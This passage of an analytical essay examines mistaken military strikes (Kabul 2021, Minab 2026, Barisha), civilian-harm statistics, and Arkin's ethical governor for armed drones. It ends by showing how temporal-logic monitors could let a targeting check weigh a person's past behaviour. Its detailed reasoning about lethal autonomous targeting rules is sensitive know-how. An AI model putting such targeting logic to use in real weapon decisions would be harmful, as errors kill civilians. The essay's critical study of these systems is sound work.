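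The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American charity, Nutrition and Education International. Reporters from The New York Times reconstructed his day from security cameras and interviews with his colleagues. The suspicious address was his boss's house, where he had collected a laptop. He had driven colleagues to work and gone with them to a Taliban-controlled police station to ask permission to hand out food. The containers held water, which he was taking home because of a shortage in his neighbourhood. Children ran out to meet the car. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

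The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, within three weeks of the strike. AP (2026) contrasted that speed with the long silence over Minab. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November. He found no violation of law and no negligence, and called it an honest mistake. He attributed it to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new observations as support for existing beliefs. The second explosion was most likely a gas tank. Said's team also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought an observer could easily have missed it.

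Confirmation bias explains how eight hours of watching an innocent man could make observers more certain that he was guilty. Suppose a crew begins by giving even odds that a car belongs to a bomber. Over the day it sees twelve things, such as a stop, a passenger or a bag, that are equally likely whether the driver is a bomber or an aid worker. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds should still be even. If the crew instead reads each one as slightly suspicious, with a ratio of 1.3, it ends the day with odds of 23 to 1 and is 96% sure. In this example, longer surveillance would make the crew's confidence even less reliable.

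Some of what Ahmadi did that day suggested that he was not a bomber. He visited a police station held by the Taliban, which would have been a strange risk for an Islamic State bomber because the two groups are enemies. The crew may not have recognised the building, or may have thought that he was there for reconnaissance. Nearly anything he did could be explained as the behaviour of a bomber, just as the Uruzgan crew found a way to explain why a convoy it thought hostile was driving the wrong way.

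When observers fit contrary evidence like this into their case, the case can become more convincing as well as more certain, because it comes to explain so many separate facts. Observers can guard against this by writing down at the start what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Said recommended a version of this, proposing that strike cells include a "red team" to question the others' conclusions, and that the cells check more carefully for civilians before firing.

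The initial suspicion had some basis. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said that militants fired rockets at the airport the next morning from another white Corolla, close to the house where the surveillance had begun. Analysts may have had good information about a car but applied it to the wrong one. The crew then tracked the wrong man, Ahmadi, almost perfectly all day.

### The school in Minab

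The strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, is a different kind of case because it involved a building on which analysts had kept a record for years. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Images from 2016 show a fence dividing the compound and a separate entrance to one part, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That part had become the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, while the Guard kept the rest. American planners still listed the school's building as part of a naval facility.

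American missiles hit the compound on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Saturday is a school day in Iran. AP's reconstruction found that teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were calling parents to fetch their children. One father collected his son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Several munitions struck at least five buildings, and the school collapsed.

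Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Airwars (2026) recorded at least two missiles hitting the school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others were local children, many from the Baluch minority. Neither group was a lawful target, and the school's location next to a base did not make it one.

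#### How the old record survived

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, and made a note of it. A letter from senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites press reports that the analyst entered the note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official American targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. An American official told AP that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

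The problem went beyond one lost message. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. Planners used seven-year-old images for Minab. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes ten or twenty years old. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that using outdated imagery was common. He regarded an initial image as the start of a targeter's work, to be followed by more checking.

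The software that staff use to develop targets had also displayed alerts that the data was old and needed checking again. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they were hurrying to supply targets for the start of the war. Cohen later reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that two sources saw this decision as a direct contributor to the strike. The senators observed that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time.

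A stale record is dangerous because a strike can hit the wrong target even when every later step works perfectly. The coordinates were right, the missile was accurate and the target was on an approved list. The record was also right about the rest of the compound. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An officer who spot-checked the list could easily have found nearly all of its entries correct.

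The risk of striking a building that has passed to civilian use grows with the age of the data and the length of the target list. As an invented example, if one military building in 200 passes to civilian use each year, about 3.4% will have done so after seven years, or 34 on a list of 1,000. With information a month old, the expected number is less than one. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, with help from the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). No public figure exists for how many entries on that target list were out of date.

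Pattern-of-life analysis could easily have caught the error. Hundreds of children arrived at the building every school day, where any aircraft or satellite passing at the right hour could see them. Watching it on one school morning in February would have been more useful than the whole file. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong, since the planners had weeks and the warnings were on their screens.

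#### People, software and speed

Many critics at first blamed artificial intelligence. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it looked like a common human mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports much the same account from former military officials and others familiar with the bombing. The public evidence supports them on the origin of the mistake, a database entry that people failed to correct.

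Lawfare argues that AI can magnify old sources of error, such as confirmation bias, because it lets each operator attack more targets in the same time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Minab fits this argument only loosely, since there is no public evidence that Maven chose the school or hid the alerts. But commanders who want 1,000 targets in a day have a reason to click past a warning that a target needs another look.

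The Pentagon had also cut staff who might have checked the target. Bryant told AP that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had greatly reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant worked, and that this stopped it updating the lists of hospitals, schools and other places that forces must not attack. He said it was well known in the Pentagon that the lists were out of date.

#### The unpublished inquiry

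Reuters first reported on 5 March that investigators in an internal inquiry thought American forces were probably responsible. Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, said that a formal investigation would then take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April, and Central Command has held them since.

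Accounts of the delay differ. Cohen's sources said that Central Command restricted access to the interviews, and that leaders never ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike. They suspected that leaders feared an embarrassing result. An American official told Cohen that the formal investigation replaced that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years that needed more examination. President Trump has said he does not think anyone will ever establish what happened, but has accepted that old intelligence may be to blame.

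In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in the story, but the claim agrees with what an American official told AP in July. Also in September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was making more use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could be good at this, since comparing an old label with a new image is a dull task that people skip, but it would need access to the tools where notes like the one from 2019 end up.

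In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays the story, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. By early December there was still no word of its publication. The account of the 2019 note and the ignored alerts therefore rests on anonymous officials, though several news organisations have obtained matching versions.

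### The van at Barisha

By contrast, the attack on the olive workers' van during the al-Baghdadi raid of October 2019, at Barisha in north-western Syria, went wrong after too little observation. The soldiers fired soon after Maven's software detected the van, and they had no information about where it had been, who owned it or whether it used that road every evening.

The military said that the van had kept approaching after warning shots, which the soldiers took as a sign of hostile intent. The survivor told NPR that he and his friends did not know what was happening. Both accounts could be true, because a driver under fire from a helicopter in the dark may well speed up, which would look like an attack from the air.

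Ten minutes of earlier video might have shown three men leaving an olive press in the van, but the software supplied only a detection, with no record of the van's earlier movements. The soldiers still had a better excuse than the planners of the Minab strike, because they had minutes to decide during a raid on a man who could expect his followers to help him.

### How many strikes go wrong

Five strikes cannot show how often such mistakes happen, and journalists chose to investigate these because something had gone badly wrong. Several governments and organisations have tried to count more widely.

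The classified documents that The Intercept published in 2015 include results from Operation Haymaker, a campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly nine in ten of the people killed were not the intended targets.

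The documents do not show that nine in ten of the dead were civilians, though the figure is sometimes quoted that way. Commanders seldom travel alone, so many of the others killed may have been fighters. But the military classed the unintended dead as enemies killed in action unless evidence emerged that they were not, and in remote valleys there was hardly anyone to provide that evidence. The number of civilians among them could therefore be anywhere from none to most.

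In July 2016, the Obama administration reported that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. By its count, civilians were 2% to 5% of the dead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, using press reports and local sources, put civilian deaths in the same period at 380 to 801.

The government's count of civilian deaths depends heavily on how it classifies the people killed. The Associated Press counted 38 civilians and tribal police killed at Datta Khel. If the government had accepted that count, the strike would make up between a third and three-fifths of its seven-year total. The government did not break the total down by strike, so outsiders cannot tell how it classified the elders. President Trump ended annual publication of these totals in 2019.

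The journalist Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm, mostly from the war against Islamic State, and The New York Times published her analysis in December 2021. The Pentagon had cited misidentification (mistaking civilians or their property for the enemy) in only 4% of the cases where it accepted that civilians had died. Khan visited the sites of many strikes in Iraq and Syria and talked to survivors. She found that misidentification was involved in 17% of the incidents there and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

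The gap between 4% and 17% probably arose because the Pentagon's reviewers mostly worked from the same video and intelligence that had misled the people who approved the strike, and rarely visited a site or interviewed a survivor. They could see an unexpected child run into the frame, but could not easily tell that people identified as fighters were a family. Khan's 17% may not hold for all strikes either, because it covers only sites she could reach.

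Her figures also imply that a case of mistaken identity harms, on average, more than twice as many civilians as an incident of another kind, since such cases make up 17% of incidents but cause a third of the casualties. This makes sense, because in a strike on the wrong people everyone at the aiming point is a civilian.

These files cannot show whether software made the errors more or less common. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of them, including those released to The New York Times, and found that they do not cover the technology used to select the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a February 2024 strike, Central Command said there was no indication that AI had played any part.

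The best available comparison comes from Somalia, where American forces used Maven early. Shabibi counted 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths before the forces introduced it, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths afterwards. Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to about 0.52. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia at the same time, which could explain the whole increase.

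The increase is also small enough to be partly luck. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the difference is 19 deaths, which two or three bad strikes could account for. The figures do count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since a large improvement ought to have been visible even under looser rules. They also leave out mistaken strikes on people who were not civilians. In September 2016, before Maven, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 members of friendly forces who had been misidentified.

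### When watching longer has helped

Lawrence Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, studied classified data on strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a piloted aircraft, even though drones can stay over a target for many hours. Lewis and his co-author Sarah Holewinski thought this was partly because jet pilots had received more training in avoiding civilian harm. The two kinds of aircraft may also have flown different missions, so the factor of ten is a poor measure of the drones themselves.

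There is better evidence for rules that require commanders to find out who is present. In 2009 General McChrystal restricted air strikes on houses in Afghanistan. In August 2010 his successor, General David Petraeus, prohibited strikes, with narrow exceptions, when a commander could not determine whether civilians were there. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 359 civilian deaths from air attacks in 2009 and 171 in 2010, a fall of 52%, even though the number of foreign troops rose. Other things changed too, and the rules also led soldiers to call for fewer strikes. But a commander who has to rule out civilians must either keep watching or hold fire, and either course spares people.

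Longer observation has helped spare civilians in some operations. By studying Zawahiri's habits, the CIA was able to kill him on his balcony while his family, elsewhere in the house, survived. In early 2022 American forces were watching a house in Atmeh, in north-western Syria, where al-Baghdadi's successor as Islamic State leader lived on the top floor. They learned that a family with no known connection to the group lived on the ground floor. President Biden sent soldiers instead of ordering an air strike, and the family came out alive when the soldiers called to them. The Islamic State leader then blew himself up, and rescue workers counted 13 dead, including six children.

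## What Arkin's ethical governor remembers between decisions

An ethical governor could use information such as the presence of the family on the ground floor at Atmeh only if it reached the software in a form its rules cover. Arkin's 2009 prototype is a good test case because his team published its algorithm. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that researchers generally regard Arkin's governor as the first working software of its kind.

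### One cycle

The prototype governs a simulated drone that flies a set route looking for enemy soldiers, vehicles and tanks. Each time the drone proposes to fire, the software goes through the same steps.

1. Proposal. The behavioural controller, the part of the robot that turns sensor readings into actions, proposes an attack. For the demonstrations, Arkin's team set it to propose one on every enemy target the drone identified, to give the governor something to stop.

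2. Evidence. An evidence generator takes the sensor readings, the proposed action, the mission's map and any outside intelligence, and turns them into true-or-false statements. One might be that the target is inside a kill zone, an area where the mission allows attacks. Another might be that the target is near a hospital.

3. Posting. The generator puts these statements on the evidence blackboard, the store on which the governor tests its rules.

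4. Testing. A program called the constraint interpreter fetches every active rule and tests it against the statements on the blackboard.

5. Release or suppression. If the rules allow the attack, the governor chooses a weapon and an aiming point and lets the command through. Otherwise it blocks the command, and the drone resumes its mission. It also reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or a human commander can change the plan.

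Arkin's team call each rule a constraint and store it as a short form. This is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text protecting buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and so on |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

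The descriptions are for human readers. The interpreter uses the logical form, which is true when the sensors have identified the target as an enemy and the target is close to a landmark.

A constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and the interpreter tests them in a fixed order. It first checks that the target is sufficiently "discriminated", meaning identified with enough certainty. Every prohibition must then be false, and at least one obligation must be true. With D for the identification, F for the prohibitions and O for the obligations, an attack passes only if

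D AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR … ) AND (O1 OR O2 OR … )

A single prohibition blocks an attack, however many obligations favour it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, gave accountability as a reason for also requiring an obligation to attack. The operator has to read and accept each obligation before every mission, so if the robot kills someone, a person has agreed to the rule that required it.

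An attack that passes these tests must still be proportionate. The governor searches the drone's weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians, and compares that harm with the target's importance, which is rated on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second demonstration, the mission requires attacks on enemy convoys, and the drone finds one between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though it may kill whoever is in the taxi. Arkin's team invented the weapon statistics and the scale for the demonstration.

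### What the two memories hold

The design has a long-term and a short-term memory, named for how long the rules they hold stay in force. Long-term memory contains prohibitions from the law of war, which apply on every mission and which nobody can change without two-key permission. Short-term memory contains the rules for the current mission, such as where the drone may attack and which targets it must attack. Neither memory has a place to record a person's past behaviour, such as a visit to a certain house.

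The software recomputes the observations on the blackboard every time the drone proposes to fire. They describe the drone and its target at that moment. Wiping the blackboard after every decision would not change the next one.

The governor stores a few facts about the world for the whole mission, including the boundaries of the kill zones. The people who prepared the mission supply these facts, which may be out of date. If a governor with a rule against attacking schools had checked the strike on Minab, and the weapon's own sensors had not recognised a school, its evidence would have come from the American target file. That file listed a naval facility, so the rule would not have applied.

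Recomputing the evidence for each decision can also make a wrongful identification more likely the longer someone is observed. Suppose the sensors classify a farmer every second, each time with a 1% chance of wrongly rating him as a fighter with enough certainty to pass the test. If the errors are independent, the chance that he passes at least once in a hundred seconds is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Even if the governor had blocked 99 proposals to strike him, it would have no record of them that could count against the hundredth. Arkin's team left open how the system would combine evidence, so a later version could average the readings.

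One branch of the algorithm does refer to the past. If a prohibition has blocked the attack, the software checks whether a "previously identified target" has surrendered or been wounded. If so, it changes the target's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The robot therefore needs a track linking this person to the earlier identification. The published algorithm does not specify where the robot stores that identification or the new status.

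The position of this branch in the algorithm also limits its use. The software reaches it only after a prohibition has already stopped the attack, so the earlier identification affects what the robot does next but not whether it fires in that cycle. The protection has to come from a statement about the man's present condition, and if the sensors cannot detect that he is wounded, no such statement goes on the blackboard.

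### One statement for a whole pattern of life

The rules take account of whether someone regularly fights for an armed group, or is taking part in an attack today, only through the statement TargetDiscriminated. The sensors assign each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a number for how certain the classification is. Somebody sets a threshold for each class before the mission, and a target counts as discriminated if its number reaches the threshold.

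Past behaviour could affect a target's classification in two ways. The program that calculates the certainty of the classification could use a week of tracking instead of one image. The design also provides for a feed from the Global Information Grid, the American military's information network, so that reports from other aircraft or from informants could adjust the classification. Arkin's team had not yet chosen a method for this adjustment but expected it to be probabilistic.

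Either way, the week is reduced to one number before the governor applies its rules. If the threshold is 0.90 and the bomb-layer and the man clearing his ditch both score 0.92, TargetDiscriminated is true for both, and the blackboard contains nothing else about their week. The rules also do not check whether 0.92 is a real probability or a measure of resemblance like Lavender's ratings.

Arkin intended the governor to provide a second check on each attack, and it does so on questions of law. To identify the target, however, it relies on much the same classification that led the controller to propose the attack, so its approval provides little independent confirmation of the target's identity.

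The Predator crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan believed that its three vehicles carried an enemy force. If they had entered that belief into Arkin's governor, and the road had been inside a kill zone, TargetDiscriminated would have been true and the obligation to attack enemy convoys would have applied. The passengers would have counted as combatants, so the estimate of civilian harm would have been close to zero. The governor would have allowed the attack even if all its rules were correct.

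Arkin has been open about the assumption. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner wrote that accurate discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they believed that machines would eventually surpass people at it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, but lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

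The assumption is reasonable for testing one component. Engineers often give a part correct inputs to find out whether it works, and a governor that failed even then would be useless. The assumption also causes few problems against a regular army, because a tank can be recognised by its shape. But against fighters who look like everybody else, it removes most of the difficulty. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this objection, asking how anyone can ensure that a robot with a governor classifies people correctly when fighters may wear no uniform.

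Later work often makes the same assumption. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), which proposes a way to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, assumes that its example weapon has a trusted system for recognising and tracking targets.

### The funeral

In the cemetery demonstration, which Arkin, Ulam and Wagner loosely modelled on a real event, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The drone identifies the soldiers and proposes to attack them. The blackboard then records that the target is in the kill zone, is discriminated, is near a cultural landmark and is a muster (a gathering of troops). The software counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack.

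None of those statements mentions a funeral. The cemetery alone is enough to block the attack, and the governor would have blocked it whatever the soldiers were doing there. A press account quoted in Moral Machines' *guilty robots make it into nyt* (2009) blurs this point by giving the soldiers' attendance at a funeral there as the reason the robot holds its fire.

Suppose the same people hold the same funeral in an open field inside the kill zone. The statement about the landmark becomes false and the others stay true, so no prohibition applies. The mission authorises attacks on musters, and if its rules include an obligation for musters like the one for convoys, the attack passes that test too. The target's importance is 2 out of 5, which allows a low level of civilian harm. If the sensors have classified everyone present as a soldier, the estimated civilian harm is zero, and the governor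 lets the drone fire.

If everyone at the funeral is a soldier, the attack may be lawful, because fighters do not gain protection by attending one. But funerals also bring relatives, neighbours and clergy, so an observer who knew it was a funeral would expect many civilians. He could have learned this from earlier events, such as a death in the village the day before or a procession carrying a body, but the prototype's published evidence includes no statement for either. The same rules would have protected the open-air council at Datta Khel no better.

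The rule can also block an attack that the law would allow. If soldiers set up mortars among the graves, the prohibition would still apply, although the law of war can permit an attack on a landmark that the enemy is fighting from. The rule gave the right answer in the demonstration because people usually bury their dead in cemeteries, so the location was a good substitute for knowing the gathering's purpose.

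### A running total of the robot's own mistakes

Another part of Arkin's design, the ethical adaptor, does keep a record of events. It maintains a number called guilt, which rises when the robot causes more harm than expected or when an operator criticises its conduct. Arkin and colleagues point out that the robot feels nothing. The name comes from psychology, where guilt is a response to a particular act and makes people behave differently afterwards.

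After each attack, the adaptor compares the damage observed with the damage the governor had predicted, and adds to the total if the difference is larger than a set limit. In the published example, a drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage. Ground forces then find two dead non-combatants, and the drone detects a badly damaged civilian building.

Each non-combatant killed counts for 1 point. Civilian casualties one level above what the target's importance allows add 50, and excessive damage to buildings adds 25. The adaptor multiplies the sum by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

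0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The two deaths contribute only 1.5 points, and the other 56.25 come from exceeding what the mission allowed. The values are arbitrary placeholders, but under the formula a killing counts for much less if the planners had accepted it in advance.

A total of 57.75 disables the drone's largest bombs. The drone then attacks a second target with a missile, more civilians die, and the total reaches the maximum of 100. The adaptor disables every weapon, leaving the drone able to do only work such as reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during a mission, so the weapons stay off until someone has reviewed what happened or an operator takes responsibility for overriding the restriction. Arkin and colleagues argue that a machine that can stop using its weapons after unexpected events is better than one that cannot, and this seems right.

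Still, the adaptor depends on information that the dead were civilians, which soldiers on the ground supplied in the example. If the drone had been alone and had classified a family as fighters, its own damage assessment could easily have repeated the mistake, recording two enemies killed and adding nothing to the total. The American military similarly counted unintended victims in Operation Haymaker as enemies by default.

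The adaptor's response also fits some mistakes better than others. If a bomb has a wider blast than expected, it makes sense to switch to a smaller weapon. If the drone has attacked the wrong people, a smaller weapon will kill fewer people next time, but the drone is just as likely to choose the wrong target again. Raising the certainty threshold or reviewing how the system identifies fighters would help more. The design includes a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but as of 2012 Arkin's team had not built it.

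The architecture uses earlier missions in one other component, the responsibility advisor. Before launch, it can show the operator similar past missions, by robots or people, along with ethicists' opinions on whether they were acceptable. The governor does not receive these cases. Arkin and colleagues wanted any learned changes to the rules to happen between missions, so that the operator could inspect them.

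*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) contrasts ethical governors, which evaluate single actions or short plans, with its proposed measure of "mechanical guilt", which accumulates over a whole course of behaviour. This describes the governor fairly, though Arkin's adaptor already kept a cumulative total. Both measures track the machine's own conduct, not the past behaviour of a potential target.

### Readiness levels

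Arkin has since worked on testing whether autonomous weapons are fit for use. In December 2024, DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced contracts with seven organisations under a programme called ASIMOV to develop numerical benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a weapon is to perform it. ASIMOV builds no weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme lasts 24 months, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

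Two employees of Lockheed Martin, one of the contractors, wrote *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* with Arkin and Alan Wagner, and the team presented it at a workshop in 2025. They propose scoring a weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. Each score starts with a number for legal compliance. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. A letter can then mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as D for context reasoning that helps soldiers with difficult choices.

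The paper describes context reasoning only briefly and does not mention a target's past behaviour, although context reasoning sounds like the ability the 2009 governor lacks. The paper's worked example is the old convoy demonstration, with the same hospital, apartment block and taxi, and starts after the drone has identified the convoy as the enemy.

The proposed tests would nonetheless examine how well the weapon senses its targets, which the prototype took for granted. Testers would run many variants of a mission in a simulator and also record how the weapon reasons about context and whether to attack. Because the correct identifications are known in a simulator, they could count how often the weapon misidentified someone. The paper reports no test results, and it labels the diagram linking the evidence to the scores as "under development".

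In *REBAR*, another DARPA-funded team (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated drone in 215 versions of a scenario where it searches an area for targets such as a mobile radar. The drone did well at classifying civilians, enemies and other objects, and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy versions, and the team concluded that it should not be used where civilians are likely to be present. The drone failed in how it acted on correct classifications, which is the part of the problem a governor is meant to handle.

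This drone also has a short memory, which it uses to check that it has observed a target several times from different angles and given it the same label in consecutive frames before engaging. That would reduce the risk to the farmer whom the sensors misread for one second in a hundred, but not to a man whose shovel looks like a rifle in every frame.

Diller and colleagues calculate difficulty from factors such as rain, fog, altitude and the number of bystanders. In their illustration, finding an object is easiest in an open field on a clear day and hardest in a cluttered place in the rain. Users can change the factors, but with the published ones a man digging beside a road on a clear morning would be an easy case.

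## When a check on the present can stand in for the past

In clear weather, a camera may easily find a man digging beside a road. But a check that uses only the current image must classify a man clearing a ditch and a man laying a bomb the same way if their images are identical, so it will be wrong about one of them. This is true whether the check is a list of rules, a neural network or a person who has just sat down at the screen.

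Leaving the verdict to chance reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the check allows the attack with probability p, it wrongly attacks the ditch-clearer with probability p and misses the bomb-layer with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so a check that attacks only 1% of ditch-clearers will miss 99% of the bomb-layers who look like them.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) discusses the same problem in robots that get lost in office buildings. A robot without memory does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness helps because a robot that takes a wrong turn can try another, but a targeting system cannot correct a strike that kills the wrong person.

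A fighter with raised hands is protected whatever he did an hour earlier, so a check on the present can get that case right. The verdict on the man beside the road depends on the past, so the software stores a note about the past and passes it to the check along with the image. The check can then be right about every history, provided that any two histories with the same image and the same note call for the same verdict. A week of video would serve as the note, but a single word might too, so the useful question is how little the software needs to store.

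### A rule about two days and a shed

In an invented example, a drone is watching a man who stands so close to a one-room shed that a missile would destroy both. The rule allows an attack only if observers have seen him commit hostile acts on two different days, his track has not broken since, and nobody has entered the shed since observers last saw it empty. An attack that met this rule could still be unlawful, because in Melzer's view a civilian who has fought twice may have regained his protection. The rule only illustrates how a check can depend on the past.

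Logicians have a notation for such conditions, called past-time temporal logic. Two of its operators are enough here.

- "once P" is true if P is true now or was true at some earlier moment.
- "P since Q" is true if Q was true at some moment, now or earlier, and P has been true at every moment after that, up to now.

An everyday case, from Roşu, in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, is a computer that should accept a command only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. In this notation the condition is "(no logout) since login". The condition on the shed has the same form:

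(no entry) since (seen empty)

The condition about two days is a little longer. Suppose the log records one event at a time and marks every midnight with the entry "new day". Hostile acts on two different days then become:

once (hostile act AND once (new day AND once hostile act))

This is easiest to read from the inside out. There was a hostile act, then a new day began, then there was another hostile act.

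The condition on the track is ambiguous in English, because "since" could refer to either act. If it refers to the second, the drone may have lost the man on Monday night and picked up someone else, and the two acts could belong to two people. To require a single unbroken track from the first act onwards, the author of the rule can replace each "once" with "(no break) since":

(no break) since (hostile act AND (no break) since (new day AND (no break) since hostile act))

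### Four stored variables

Software can test this rule without keeping any video. Havelund and Roşu point out in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* that the truth of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on what was true one step earlier. The shed condition, for example, is true if observers see the shed empty now, or if the condition was true a moment ago and nobody is entering now. The software therefore needs only one yes-or-no variable, updated at each event, instead of the shed's whole history.

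The full rule needs four variables, one for each "since". All of them start at "no".

| Variable | Changes to yes when | Changes to no when |
|---|---|---|
| First act | Observers see a hostile act | The track breaks |
| Earlier day | A new day begins while First act is yes | The track breaks |
| Two days | Observers see a hostile act while Earlier day is yes | The track breaks |
| Shed clear | Observers see the shed empty | Somebody enters the shed |

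The rule bars the attack unless Two days and Shed clear are both yes. A program like this, which updates a small stored summary with each event and tests a rule against it, is called a monitor. In the following history, the man fires a mortar on Monday and on Tuesday, and a boy goes into the shed and comes out.

| Event | First act | Earlier day | Two days | Shed clear | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
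| 1. Man fires mortar on Monday | yes | no | no | no | Barred |
| 2. New day | yes | yes | no | no | Barred |
| 3. Man fires mortar on Tuesday | yes | yes | yes | no | Barred |
| 4. Boy enters shed | yes | yes | yes | no | Barred |
| 5. Shed seen empty | yes | yes | yes | yes | Not barred |

In a second history, the last two events happen in the opposite order. The camera shows through the open door that the shed is empty, and then the boy goes in. "Shed clear" changes to yes at the fourth event and back to no at the fifth, so the rule bars the attack.

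In both histories the door then closes, and the last image shows the same man beside the same closed shed. A memoryless check would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one, while the monitor is right about both. An unordered list of events would not be enough either, because both logs contain the same five entries.

A gap in the track also changes the verdict, even when the last image is the same. If the drone had lost the man for a minute on Monday night, the three variables about him would have gone back to no, and Tuesday's mortar would have counted as his first act.

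The starting values matter too. Havelund and Roşu distinguish a strong "since" from a weak one. The strong version requires that observers saw the shed empty at some point. The weak version is also true if nobody has entered since monitoring began, even if no one has looked inside. With the weak version, the monitor would treat a family already in the shed when the drone arrived as absent. The CIA's observers in the Shawal valley made a similar mistake about the hostages. A rule meant to protect people needs the strong version, and its variable must start at "no".

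Havelund and Roşu, who worked on software testing at a NASA research centre, wrote a program that takes a rule in this logic and generates code for a monitor. The monitor needs two bits of memory for each distinct part of the rule. The shed rule has fourteen such parts, so its monitor would need 28 bits, whether it had processed five events or five million. Roşu later showed that the memory need only grow with the number of past-time operators, of which the shed rule has four.

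Arkin's prototype recomputed its evidence for every decision, but a shortage of storage is very unlikely to have been the reason. Four yes-or-no variables for each of a million people would take up half a megabyte, less than many single photographs.

### Which summaries are enough

Designers of planning software have run into the same question. In a common model, the Markov decision process, the reward a robot earns at each step depends only on the present state and action. Many sensible goals do not fit this model because they depend on the past, such as rewarding a robot for delivering a parcel only if someone ordered it within the last five steps.

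In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove published a solution that takes rewards written in past-time logic and automatically splits each state of the world into several, one for each history that makes a difference. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), they achieved the same result by adding stored variables, at most one for each temporal operator.

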